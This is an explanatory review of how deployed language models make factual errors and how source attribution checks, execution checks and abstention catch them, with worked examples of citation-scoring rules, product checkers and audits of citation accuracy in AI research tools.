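# Source checking, execution checking and abstention in deployed language models, as separate features and as one control loop

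## Factual errors in language models and three responses to them

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the text before it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People use them to look up facts, summarise documents and do arithmetic, and some of the answers are wrong. Researchers usually call a plausible falsehood from a model a hallucination, though they disagree about exactly what the term covers.

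Developers have three main ways to limit these errors. They can have the system fetch documents and check the answer against them. They can run code or another tool to test a statement. Or they can get the model to decline to answer. All three work best on single claims, which are statements that can be true or false on their own. "The bridge opened in 1932 and cost six million pounds" contains two claims, and one may be right while the other is wrong.

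### Answering from memory

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust a model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until the model assigns high probability to the words that actually come next in a huge body of text. Nobody enters a table of facts, so whatever the model can state about Paris or photosynthesis without looking it up comes from those numbers. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this parametric memory; a plainer name is the model's memory.

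*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised picture of how recall works. When a prompt contains the tokens "Michael" and "Jordan", one step inside the model combines them into a single internal signal for Michael Jordan. That signal activates stored weights, whose output raises the signals for "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". Those signals make some next words much more likely than others. According to *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), however, real models spread a single fact across the parameters of several layers and can retrieve it by more than one route. They do not store facts as separate entries with their sources attached.

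A model can also store a fact and fail to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model may answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to say which band played its first gig there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them directly. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Requiring four correct answers out of four is a demanding test of knowledge. Developers are also likely to favour Wikipedia in training, so models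 probably store a smaller share of more obscure facts.

A model may get an obscure fact wrong because the fact is missing from its training text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. A model trained on enough text gets spelling and grammar right even in new sentences because they follow patterns, but birthdays don't. If the date is missing from the training text, the model still spreads its probability over possible dates, any of which makes a grammatical sentence.

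Kalai and colleagues turn this into a mathematical bound. They consider a second task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones, on a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors. Any language model can do the sorting: it accepts a statement if its probability for that statement exceeds a threshold. The bound is then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of statements it misclassifies. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ is the gap between the probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their true frequency. There are 364 wrong birthdays for each right one, so |V|/|E| is small, and pretraining tends to make δ small as well. A model that cannot tell right dates from wrong ones must therefore generate wrong ones. In a simplified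 setting, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. The bound applies to models that have only been pretrained, and later training can reduce errors below it, most obviously by teaching the model to reply "I don't know".

That later training works, up to a point. For Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers traced signals inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a circuit, on by default, that makes the model decline for lack of information. A separate signal for familiar names suppresses it. Asked about Michael Jordan, the model answers; asked about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name, it declines. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" signal by hand, the model replied that Batkin plays chess. The same misfire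 can happen without any tampering, when a name is familiar but the model has nothing else on the person. (Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.)

Tests of models' answers fit this account. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked several models short questions about real but little-known artworks and research papers, and about ones the researchers had made up. The models were more likely to decline to answer about the made-up items and did worse on the real ones, perhaps because the training text contained just enough about them to make a guess worthwhile.

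### Why the wording gives little warning

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, report how three popular chatbots replied when asked what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude gave an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included an "I don't know" or a request for context.

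Language models state errors confidently partly because they produce a sentence's tone the same way as its content, by predicting likely text. Training on human ratings adds to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a model tuned to their ratings learns to sound confident whether or not its facts are right.

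Models sometimes hedge, and their hedges carry a little information. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that the accuracy of answers containing a given confidence phrase varied considerably from one set of questions to another. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found similar variation in the internal confidence behind each phrase, although the order of the phrases stayed roughly the same for most models. So a given model's answers may well be more reliable when it uses "almost certainly" than when it uses "possibly", but a reader cannot convert either phrase into a probability. Readers still tend to trust a confident tone. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports this problem across English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin.

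Asking a model to show its working is not a reliable check on its answer, because the explanation may not match the computation that produced the answer. Anthropic found that when Claude adds 36 and 59, one internal path estimates the sum while another works out the last digit. Yet Claude's explanation of how it got 95 describes carrying the one. When Claude was asked for the cosine of a large number, its explanation sometimes included a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of.

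### Four faults

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much a company's revenue grew from 2023 to 2025, and what share of the growth came from overseas. The chatbot has the company's annual reports, which give revenue of 80 million for 2023 and 100 million for 2025 but contain nothing on overseas sales. Its draft answer is "20%, mostly overseas".

Revenue rose by 20 million, which is 25% of the 2023 figure. The draft had the correct revenue figures but miscalculated the percentage by dividing by the 2025 figure.

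"Mostly overseas" might be true, but if the chatbot cites the reports for it, the answer contains a claim that its source does not support. If the company has never published a regional breakdown and no other record exists, the chatbot has also answered an unanswerable question. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) includes a similar test, in which the model receives a document that lacks a certain value and the researchers check whether it makes one up.

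The remaining fault is a false claim from memory. The chatbot would make one if it had no reports and gave the 2023 revenue as 90 million.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a common split between factuality errors, which conflict with the world, and faithfulness errors, which depart from the material in the prompt. An answer can be factual but unfaithful. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text gives Google's founding year as 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but contradicts the text. Arithmetic errors are hard to place in these schemes. Fan and colleagues exclude reasoning errors from hallucination altogether, while *HalluScore* (2026) counts an invented reply to an unanswerable question as a hallucination but treats some other wrong outputs as ordinary errors. For someone building a product,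 it is more useful to classify errors by what would have caught them.

### What each response catches and misses

| Fault | Retrieval with an attribution check | Execution check | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim from memory | Catches it if a reliable document covers the point | Helps only if a tool can compute or look up the answer | Catches it only if the system detects its own uncertainty |
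| Claim that its source does not support | Catches it | Usually has nothing to run | Helps only if the system notices the missing evidence |
| Wrong calculation from correct inputs | May miss it, since the inputs match the source | Catches it | Misses it if the model is confident in the result |
| Answer to a question that cannot be answered | Can expose the lack of a source | Usually has nothing to run | Catches it |

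Retrieval means fetching documents from a search engine or a collection and giving them to the model before or while it answers. Fan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, on 500 difficult conversations about law, research, medicine and coding, and measured an average hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. On the research questions, search cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of claims still went beyond what the cited work contained. In one case, a model correctly named the paper behind SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but attributed "time-sensitive knowledge" to it, although the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

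An attribution check tests whether the cited source supports the claim, in the sense that a reader who accepted the source would have to accept the claim too. But the source itself may be unreliable. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put questions about circulating rumours to several chatbots from February 2026 and logged 39 major errors in five months. One Gemini model claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence. An attribution check would pass that claim if the articles contain the story.

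An execution check can catch the wrong percentage. It runs something (code, a database query, a logic solver) and compares the result with the claim. Here one line of code, (100 − 80) / 80, gives 25% and shows that the draft is wrong. Models can fail at tasks this mechanical. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in all ten trials. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which makes letters hard to count. A reasoning model from the same company got it right by spelling the word out. These errors have a different origin from the missing birthdays. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) found no statistical reason for pretraining to produce them, since arithmetic follows rules that a model can in principle learn.

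But a program's result is only as reliable as what goes into it. If the system has picked up the wrong revenue figure, the program will compute a precise but wrong growth rate. A model that writes both the draft and the test may divide by 100 million again and confirm the 20%. No program can calculate an overseas share from two company totals.

The third response is abstention, which means withholding all or part of an answer because knowledge or evidence is insufficient. A good reply to the invented question would give the 25% and add that the reports contain no overseas figures. Some need for abstention will always remain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the 2025 paper, notes that some real-world questions have no available answer, however large the model or good its search. Abstention does little to prevent errors made with high confidence, such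 as the familiar-name misfire. It also withholds some answers that would have been right.

### Answer rate and precision

Two numbers show this drawback. The answer rate is the share of questions a system attempts; papers such as *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) call it coverage. Precision is the share of attempted answers that are correct. If a system gets 100 questions, attempts 80 and answers 60 correctly, its answer rate is 80% and its precision is 75%.

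Suppose the developers make the model more cautious, and it declines 20 more questions, 15 that it would have got wrong and 5 that it would have got right. It now attempts 60 questions and gets 55 right. The answer rate falls to 60%, precision rises to about 92%, and wrong answers fall from 20 to 5. But accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, also falls, from 60% to 55%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would therefore place the cautious version lower.

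Real leaderboards reward guessing. On SimpleQA, as Kalai and colleagues point out, OpenAI's o4-mini attempts almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong, yet it scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which declines more often and makes far fewer errors. *KGHaluBench* (2026) has a cleaner comparison between two small, older models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which each gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of its questions. Llama was wrong on 30.0% and declined the rest, while Gemma was wrong on 58.7% and declined almost nothing. About 56% of the answers Llama attempted were therefore acceptable, compared with 40% of Gemma's. Models can also be too cautious. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the same questions. How readily a model should decline depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do to the user.

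Published "hallucination rates" use different denominators. The first system above gave 20 wrong answers, which is 20% of all questions and 25% of those it attempted. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) counts wrong guesses as a share of the questions where the model did not know the answer. If that means every question without a correct answer, the same system has a rate of 50%.

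## What it means for a source to support a claim

A chatbot that searches the web usually puts a link or numbered marker after a sentence, and readers take this to mean that the source supports the sentence. Anyone building an attribution check to test whether it does must first define what counts as support.

Researchers often use the definition "attributable to identified sources" from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, turned it into an instruction for human raters. The rater puts "According to cited webpages" in front of a sentence from the answer and decides whether an ordinary reader would agree with the combined statement. The rater also considers the question and the rest of the answer, because a sentence such as "It opened in 1932" means little alone.

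Support in this sense does not guarantee truth. *PAGR* (Wang and Wu, 2026) proves that a retrieval system that derives new facts by sound logical rules will derive only true ones, provided that its sources are true. Adding a document to the system does not make the document true.

### Five properties of a citation

People who call a claim "cited" may mean any of five properties. Each row of the table gives a citation that has one property but lacks the next. The night-life passage comes from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024).

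| Property that holds | Claim | What the citation leads to | Property that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pointer leads to a real passage | The capital of Germany is Berlin | A page about the Paris metro | The passage is on the topic |
| The passage is on the topic | The capital of Germany is Berlin | "Berlin has the best night-life" | The passage supports the claim |
| The passage supports the claim | The capital of Germany is Bonn | A West German atlas from 1985 that gives Bonn as the capital | The claim is true |
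| The claim is true | The capital of Germany is Berlin | An encyclopedia entry that gives Berlin as the capital, though the model answered from memory | The model relied on the passage |

Some citations fail before the first row of the table because the cited source doesn't exist. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, a paper on their own company's checking software, mention an American lawsuit in which eight of nine citations from a law firm's AI tool were fictitious. Anyone can catch these by trying to look up the cases. The properties further down take more work to check. Testing support requires reading the passage, and testing truth requires consulting other sources. Reliance doesn't show in the text, because a model that had used the encyclopedia could have produced the same answer and citation.

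A claim can also be true when the cited passage doesn't support it, as when the model says Berlin is the capital but cites the night-life passage. A model can also rely on a passage that doesn't contain the claim. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the passage and the passage both supports the statement and causally affected it. Other papers use "faithfulness" for support alone, so "reliance" is a clearer word for the causal part.

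### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu and colleagues also defined the two standard scores. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. Citation precision, which is separate from the precision of answers, is the share of citations that help support their sentence. A month later, *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) automated both scores in ALCE, a benchmark of 3,000 questions. Researchers still use the ALCE versions, and *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) adapts them to sources that are not plain text.

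ALCE replaces the human raters with an entailment model, a classifier φ that takes two texts and outputs 1 if the first implies the second and 0 otherwise. For a sentence s with a set of cited passages C, the rules are:

- The sentence has recall 1 if φ(C, s) = 1, with all the passages in C joined together. Otherwise it has recall 0.
- A citation c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1. In words, the passage does not support the sentence alone, and the others manage without it.
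- A citation has precision 1 if its sentence has recall 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise it has precision 0.

The benchmark then averages recall over sentences and precision over citations. Here is an invented answer of three sentences with five citations.

| Sentence | Cited passages | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932. | A gives the opening date; B describes another bridge | Yes | A |
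| It cost six million pounds and carries eight lanes of traffic. | C gives only the cost; D gives only the number of lanes | Yes, jointly | C and D |
| Most drivers use it to get to work. | E gives only the number of vehicles per day | No | None |

Citation recall is 2/3 and citation precision is 3/5. Passage B is irrelevant because A supports the sentence without it. Neither C nor D supports its sentence alone, but together they do, so both count toward precision.

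The human version gives the same result here. The two versions differ when partial sources overlap. Suppose the second sentence also cites a passage F, which, like C, gives only the cost. Liu and colleagues would count C, D and F, since each contributes part of the support. Under ALCE, only D would count. C and F would both be irrelevant, because the sentence is still supported when either one is removed.

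Precision discourages a system from citing everything, since an answer that cited the whole web for every sentence would have high recall. A system can also score well on both precision and recall by copying a source. When Gao and colleagues returned the top search result as the answer and cited it as its own source, the citation scores were almost perfect. ALCE therefore also measures fluency and correctness.

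Averages hide other faults. A sentence with one supported claim and one invented claim has recall 0, the same as a sentence that is entirely wrong. All citations also count equally. Wallat and colleagues describe a model that was asked how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. It cited several documents for the title, which was already in the question, and none for the answer, "three months".

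### The steps of an attribution check

Checking claim by claim avoids the all-or-nothing problem. In the earlier example, the company's annual reports give its revenue but nothing on overseas sales. This time the chatbot gets the arithmetic right and answers "Revenue grew 25% from 2023 to 2025, mostly overseas".

The system first splits the answer into claims. Here, the claims are that revenue grew 25% from 2023 to 2025 and that most of that growth came from overseas. The system has to write out the second claim in full, since a checker that received only "mostly overseas" could not identify what was overseas.

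The system then finds a passage for each claim. If the answer has citations, it should use the cited passage; otherwise it searches for one. The amount of text it passes on matters. In *Trust but Verify*, Rawte, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested a pipeline called DAVinCI on FEVER, a large collection of claims that people wrote for checking against Wikipedia. One of DAVinCI's classifiers had an accuracy of 0.48 with the whole evidence passage and 0.30 with a short extract chosen by another model.

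Next, a classifier labels each pair of claim and passage as supported, contradicted or not enough information. The label depends on how strict the classifier is. The figure "25%" follows from the two revenue figures but may not appear in the reports. In that case, a strict classifier would answer "not enough information", while a more lenient one would do the division. Rounding can also change the label. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3 checked claims against statistical tables and tended to call a claim false if it rounded a number, until the researchers changed the prompt to allow rounding.

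At this point, DAVinCI also changes the verdict to "not enough information" if the classifier's confidence is below 0.6. When the researchers raised this threshold from 0.7 to 0.9, the accuracy of one classifier fell from 0.38 to 0.31 because more claims received that label. The pipeline raised the best accuracy on FEVER only from 0.42 to 0.48, while guessing among the three labels would score about a third. Rawte and colleagues also describe tracing claims to components inside the model, but the tests they report use evidence that came with the datasets.

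Finally, the system combines the verdicts. When a claim has several passages, DAVinCI takes a majority vote or a weighted average, which works if each passage addresses the whole claim. It would fail for the growth figure if one report gave only the 2023 revenue and another only the 2025 revenue, because neither supports 25% alone. ALCE avoids this by joining the passages first. The system also has to combine verdicts across claims. Under the strictest rule, an answer passes only if every claim in it has support, so the company answer fails because of its overseas claim. If the system keeps the separate verdicts, it can delete that claim and keep the 25% figure.

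### String matching, trained classifiers and judges

Matching words takes less computation than any other way of comparing a claim with a passage. If an answer contains a quotation, a program can search the source for that exact text and determine with certainty whether it appears. But word matching cannot recognise a paraphrase, and it ignores context. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* gives the example of a bank whose source text lists a charge of 23.99% for late payment of credit card bills. A chatbot answers that the *transaction* charge on the card is 23.99%, which matches the figure in the source but is not supported by it.

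Classifiers trained on labelled pairs of texts can handle paraphrase. ALCE uses one with 11 billion parameters, whose judgements matched those of human raters 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision.

The remaining option is to give a general-purpose language model the claim and the passage and ask for a verdict, which researchers call using a language model as judge. For *LLMpedia* (2026), a human annotator reviewed samples of such verdicts and agreed with 87.9–93.9% of the "supported" and "insufficient" ones. The samples held only 99 and 30 verdicts, and the annotator's task was to agree or disagree with an existing verdict, which may have encouraged agreement.

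The LLM-AggreFact test set allows a direct comparison of checkers on 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, each with a source document and a human label. The leaderboard reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so random guessing would score 50%. Hobbs and Hinson list the best published results as of 15 November 2026. The top model, which has 27 billion parameters and specialises in closed questions, scored 79.5%, and a version a third of its size scored 77.8%. Hobbs and Hinson's own system, GauntletScore, combines three models and also scored 79.5%. The most powerful of the three, a general-purpose frontier model, scored 79.6% when tested alone on about a tenth of the claims.

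GauntletScore's developers were testing their own product, though they froze it before the test and released its verdict on every claim. Its score has a margin of error of about one point either way, so the top results are effectively tied. A larger checker improves results very little here. The material being checked matters far more, with GauntletScore's results ranging from 60.0% on ExpertQA to 90.6% on REVEAL, two of the 11 datasets.

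Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error a checker makes. Two commercial models inside GauntletScore each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. Given 1,000 claims, 900 of them supported, a checker with these rates would accept 801 of the supported claims and wrongly flag 99. It would catch 67 of the 100 unsupported claims and accept the other 33. Unsupported claims would make up about 4% of the claims it accepted, down from 10% of the original set, but about 60% of its flags would be false alarms.

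The strict rule for whole answers makes false alarms even more common. If the checker's errors are independent, it will flag at least one claim in about 69% of answers made up of ten supported claims. GauntletScore reduces false alarms by counting a contradiction only when two of its models agree. Compared with the frontier model alone, it accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims and caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones.

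### What products check

Anthropic's *Citations* documents a feature that lets developers get cited answers from Claude. The developer supplies documents, and the software splits them into sentences. Claude marks its citations in a fixed format as it writes, and the software turns each mark into a quotation and a position, such as a range of characters in a text file or of pages in a PDF. Because the software produces the quotation instead of Claude, each citation should point to real text in the supplied documents.

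That satisfies the first property in the table above, but Claude still chooses which sentence to cite. In the documentation's example, the whole document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." If Claude answered that the sky is green and cited the first sentence, the quotation would be genuine but would not support the claim. The documentation describes no step that compares the claim with the quotation. According to the documentation, developers who extract data from a document should also check that every field has a value and at least one citation, because the software guarantees neither.

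At launch, Anthropic (2025) claimed that the feature improved "recall accuracy" by up to 15% in internal tests. It also quoted a customer, the financial software company Endex, as saying that its "source hallucinations and formatting issues" had fallen from 10% to 0%. Both figures are the companies' own, and the second seems to concern bad references more than unsupported claims.

Amazon Bedrock, a service for building applications on language models, has a check that compares a response with its source. It gives each response a grounding score, for whether the source supports the response, and a relevance score, for whether the response answers the question. Suppose the source says that London is the capital of the UK and Tokyo is the capital of Japan, and a user asks for the capital of Japan. "The capital of Japan is London" would get a low grounding score, and "The capital of UK is London"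 would get a low relevance score. The developer sets a minimum between 0 and 0.99 for each score. If a response scores below either minimum, Bedrock can replace it with a fixed message, or let it through and only report the result.

Bedrock offers two levels of strictness. According to AWS, the default Classic tier lowers the grounding score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences, while the Standard tier allows for reasoning and conversational wording. The same response can therefore score differently in the two tiers. Both tiers check a response against all the sources in a request together, so a response that cites document A for a fact that appears only in document B can still pass.

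*Token-Level Truth*, by the vLLM team, which works on software for running language models, describes HaluGate, an open-source checker that looks for errors at the level of words. One classifier decides whether the user's prompt calls for facts, so that the system can skip requests such as those for poems. A second compares the answer with whatever the model's tools returned and marks unsupported words. A third labels each marked passage as contradicted, unsupported or supported, and removes the marks from supported passages. In the team's example, a tool reports that the Eiffel Tower was built in 1887–1889 and is 330 metres high, the model answers "1950" and "500 meters", and HaluGate flags both as contradictions. Developers can set HaluGate to add a warning or block the answer.

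By the team's own measurements, the whole process takes roughly a tenth of a second, compared with two to five seconds for a large language model as judge. However, the word-level classifier misses nearly half of the unsupported content, and about a third of what it flags is actually supported. The third classifier can remove some of those false alarms, but it does not check what the word-level classifier missed. The vLLM team gives no accuracy figure for the full pipeline.

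### Whether the model used the passage

None of these products tests reliance, which is whether the model used the source it cites. Wallat and colleagues argue that reliance matters most in fields such as law and medicine, where the documents are hard to follow and a reader may trust an answer because it seems to come from them. They suspected that models often answer from memory and then attach a passage that looks suitable, which they call post-rationalisation.

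One study tested whether citations were faithful by copying words from a model's answer into another passage the model had been given, then asking the question again. If the citation moved to the altered passage, the model was probably matching words. The study concluded that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this sense.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control run without the copied words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When they pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article was still available.

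This happened for 9–15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia and for 2.9% on a fourth set from the web. Another version of the test, which altered only passages that the answer already cited for some other sentence, showed why the control was needed. The model cited the passage every time without the added words and 79–90% of the time with them, so the added words did not increase citations. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. Their citations moved about as often as the original model's. The study could have detected a difference of about seven percentage points, so training may have had a smaller effect.

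However, the pasted words change the passage. "Heath Ledger plays the", soon after a mention of the Joker, could look like weak support. A citation that moves is therefore better evidence of careless matching than of an answer from memory. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) found signs of such matching inside another small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They identified the components that produce a citation and concluded that the decision to cite depends heavily on shallow cues, such as a match between the names in the answer and the passage.

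### Whether the checker used the evidence

A checker can have the same fault if it compares a claim with what it learned in training instead of with the source. It will then accept a true claim even when the cited source doesn't support it. It may also accept a false claim if it learned the same falsehood as the model that wrote the answer.

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested for this by removing the evidence. They gave a checker a claim and a set of sentences, and it returned a verdict and the sentences it had used. They then deleted those sentences and asked again, repeating this for four rounds of deletions. One claim was that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. Once the supporting sentence was deleted, the correct answer was "not enough information", but one model kept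 its verdict and cited another sentence that did not support the claim.

The table shows results on FEVER. The last two columns give the remaining accuracy as a percentage of the original, so an ideal checker would score 0% in both.

| Checker | Accuracy with all the evidence | Share kept after one deletion | Share kept after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 25% | 2% |
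| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.2% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with standard training on fact-checking | 96.2% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with REAL | 95.7% | 1% | 0% |

Deng and colleagues' conclusion that off-the-shelf models rely more on memory than on the evidence is too strong for most of these numbers. Only Llama kept more than half of its accuracy after the first deletion. Gemini and Qwen lost nearly all of theirs by the fourth, so much of the accuracy they kept at first may have come from other sentences that also supported the claim. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of the test. All the models are also small or fairly old.

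The model with standard training is the clearest case. It had the highest accuracy of the six with the evidence in place, so an ordinary accuracy test would have ranked it first, but it hardly changed its verdicts when the evidence was removed. This may be partly because its training examples included no claims labelled "not enough information". But guessing between "supported" and "refuted" would be right only about half the time, and the model was still right on about 86% of claims, so it must have been drawing on memory, leftover sentences or clues in the wording of the claims.

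REAL, the method in the last row, changes the training examples. Each claim appears twice, once with its evidence and the correct verdict, and once without the evidence, labeled "not enough information". To avoid leaving usable evidence in the second version, the researchers used three other models to search for supporting sentences that the original annotators had missed. After this training, the model almost always withdrew its verdict when the evidence was removed.

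Training with REAL barely reduced accuracy on FEVER. On a set of climate change claims that neither version had seen in training, the model trained with REAL judged 74.9% correctly, compared with 84.5% for the model with standard training. Some of the standard model's extra correct verdicts may have come from memory, which REAL trains the model not to use.

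## How often citations in deployed systems support their claims

Recent audits of AI search and research tools found that about 30% to 80% of citations support the claims attached to them. The links usually work and lead to pages on the right topic, but many of those pages don't contain the cited information.

Most of the evidence concerns deep research agents, which search the web many times and then write a long report with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in this role. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested finished, publicly available products. In medicine, *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models support clinical advice with quotations. The three audits define a correct citation differently.

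| Audit | Sample | Judge | What passes | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | 14 models, 130 research questions | An unnamed model; people reviewed 50–100 of its verdicts | A citation whose page supports the facts in the sentence | 39–77% of citations from frontier models |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | 9 public products or modes, 303 questions | GPT-5; correlation of 0.62 with human labels | A citation whose page supports the statement | 31–79% of citations |
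| Zhang and colleagues | 14 models, 222 questions on four medical guidelines | DeepSeek-V4-Flash; close agreement with two of the researchers | A claim whose quotations support every part of it | 13–78% of claims |

### Working links, unsupported claims

Onweller and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC had each model investigate questions from two public benchmarks and write a report. A program matched the sentences to their links, fetched the pages and tested whether each link opened. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

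| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Passes the fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Newer models sometimes did worse than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2. Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, came second. The three open models in the study mostly failed at an earlier stage, producing a report with valid citations for only 17–40% of questions.

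Each model may have answered fewer than 130 questions. The paper reports that Haiku 4.5 produced a cited report 83.3% of the time. No whole number out of 130 gives that percentage, but 25 out of 30 does. The other success rates also fit 30 questions or a multiple of 30.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used scripts to type questions into the web pages of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Copilot, Gemini and You.com in August 2025. Just over half of the questions were about debated topics such as alternative energy, and the rest came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. GPT-5's deep research mode had the most accurate citations, at 79.1%, followed by the research modes of You.com (72.3%), Copilot (62.1%) and Perplexity (58.0%). GPT-5's ordinary search mode scored 31.4%. For Gemini, the paper's table gives 50.3% but its text gives 40.3%, which better fits the range of 40–80% in the abstract.

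Other figures in that table also look odd. It lists 58.0% of Perplexity's citations as accurate, but 97.5% of its relevant statements as unsupported by any source it listed. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge had marked as irrelevant to the question. GPT-5's deep research mode scored exactly 87.5% on three different measures. These products have also changed since August 2025.

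Some later models have similar problems. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports automatic citation faithfulness scores on scientific questions of 0.417 for GPT-5.5 Thinking and 0.528 for Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking.

### Partial support and strict judges

A citation can fail these tests and still be useful. Both web audits check each link separately, so in the earlier bridge example they would count the citations for the cost and the number of lanes as wrong, although together the two support the sentence. Onweller and colleagues' program also applies a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the link was not meant to cover.

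The judge failed a claim if the cited page contradicted it or didn't mention it, or if the judge was uncertain, so a failed claim could still be true.

The judge may not have received the whole page, either. For the relevance test, Onweller and colleagues cut each page to its first 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. They don't say whether the fact check also used the shortened text, but their pseudocode passes the same page text to both tests. If so, the judge would have failed claims whose evidence appeared only after that point.

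A follow-up from the same team, *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), gives another reason to think the pass rates are too low. The researchers tested eight models as judges on 624 pairs of claims and sources. They had deliberately put errors into about 60% of the claims, and a person had reviewed the correct verdict for every pair. The judges caught roughly 86% of even the subtlest errors, but they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the claims their sources supported.

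If 70% of a system's citations are good, a judge that rejects 30% of the good ones and accepts 10% of the bad ones would report a pass rate of 52%. The correction for the main study could be larger or smaller than this 18-point gap, because Leung and colleagues used a single document full of planted errors and the main study doesn't name its judge.

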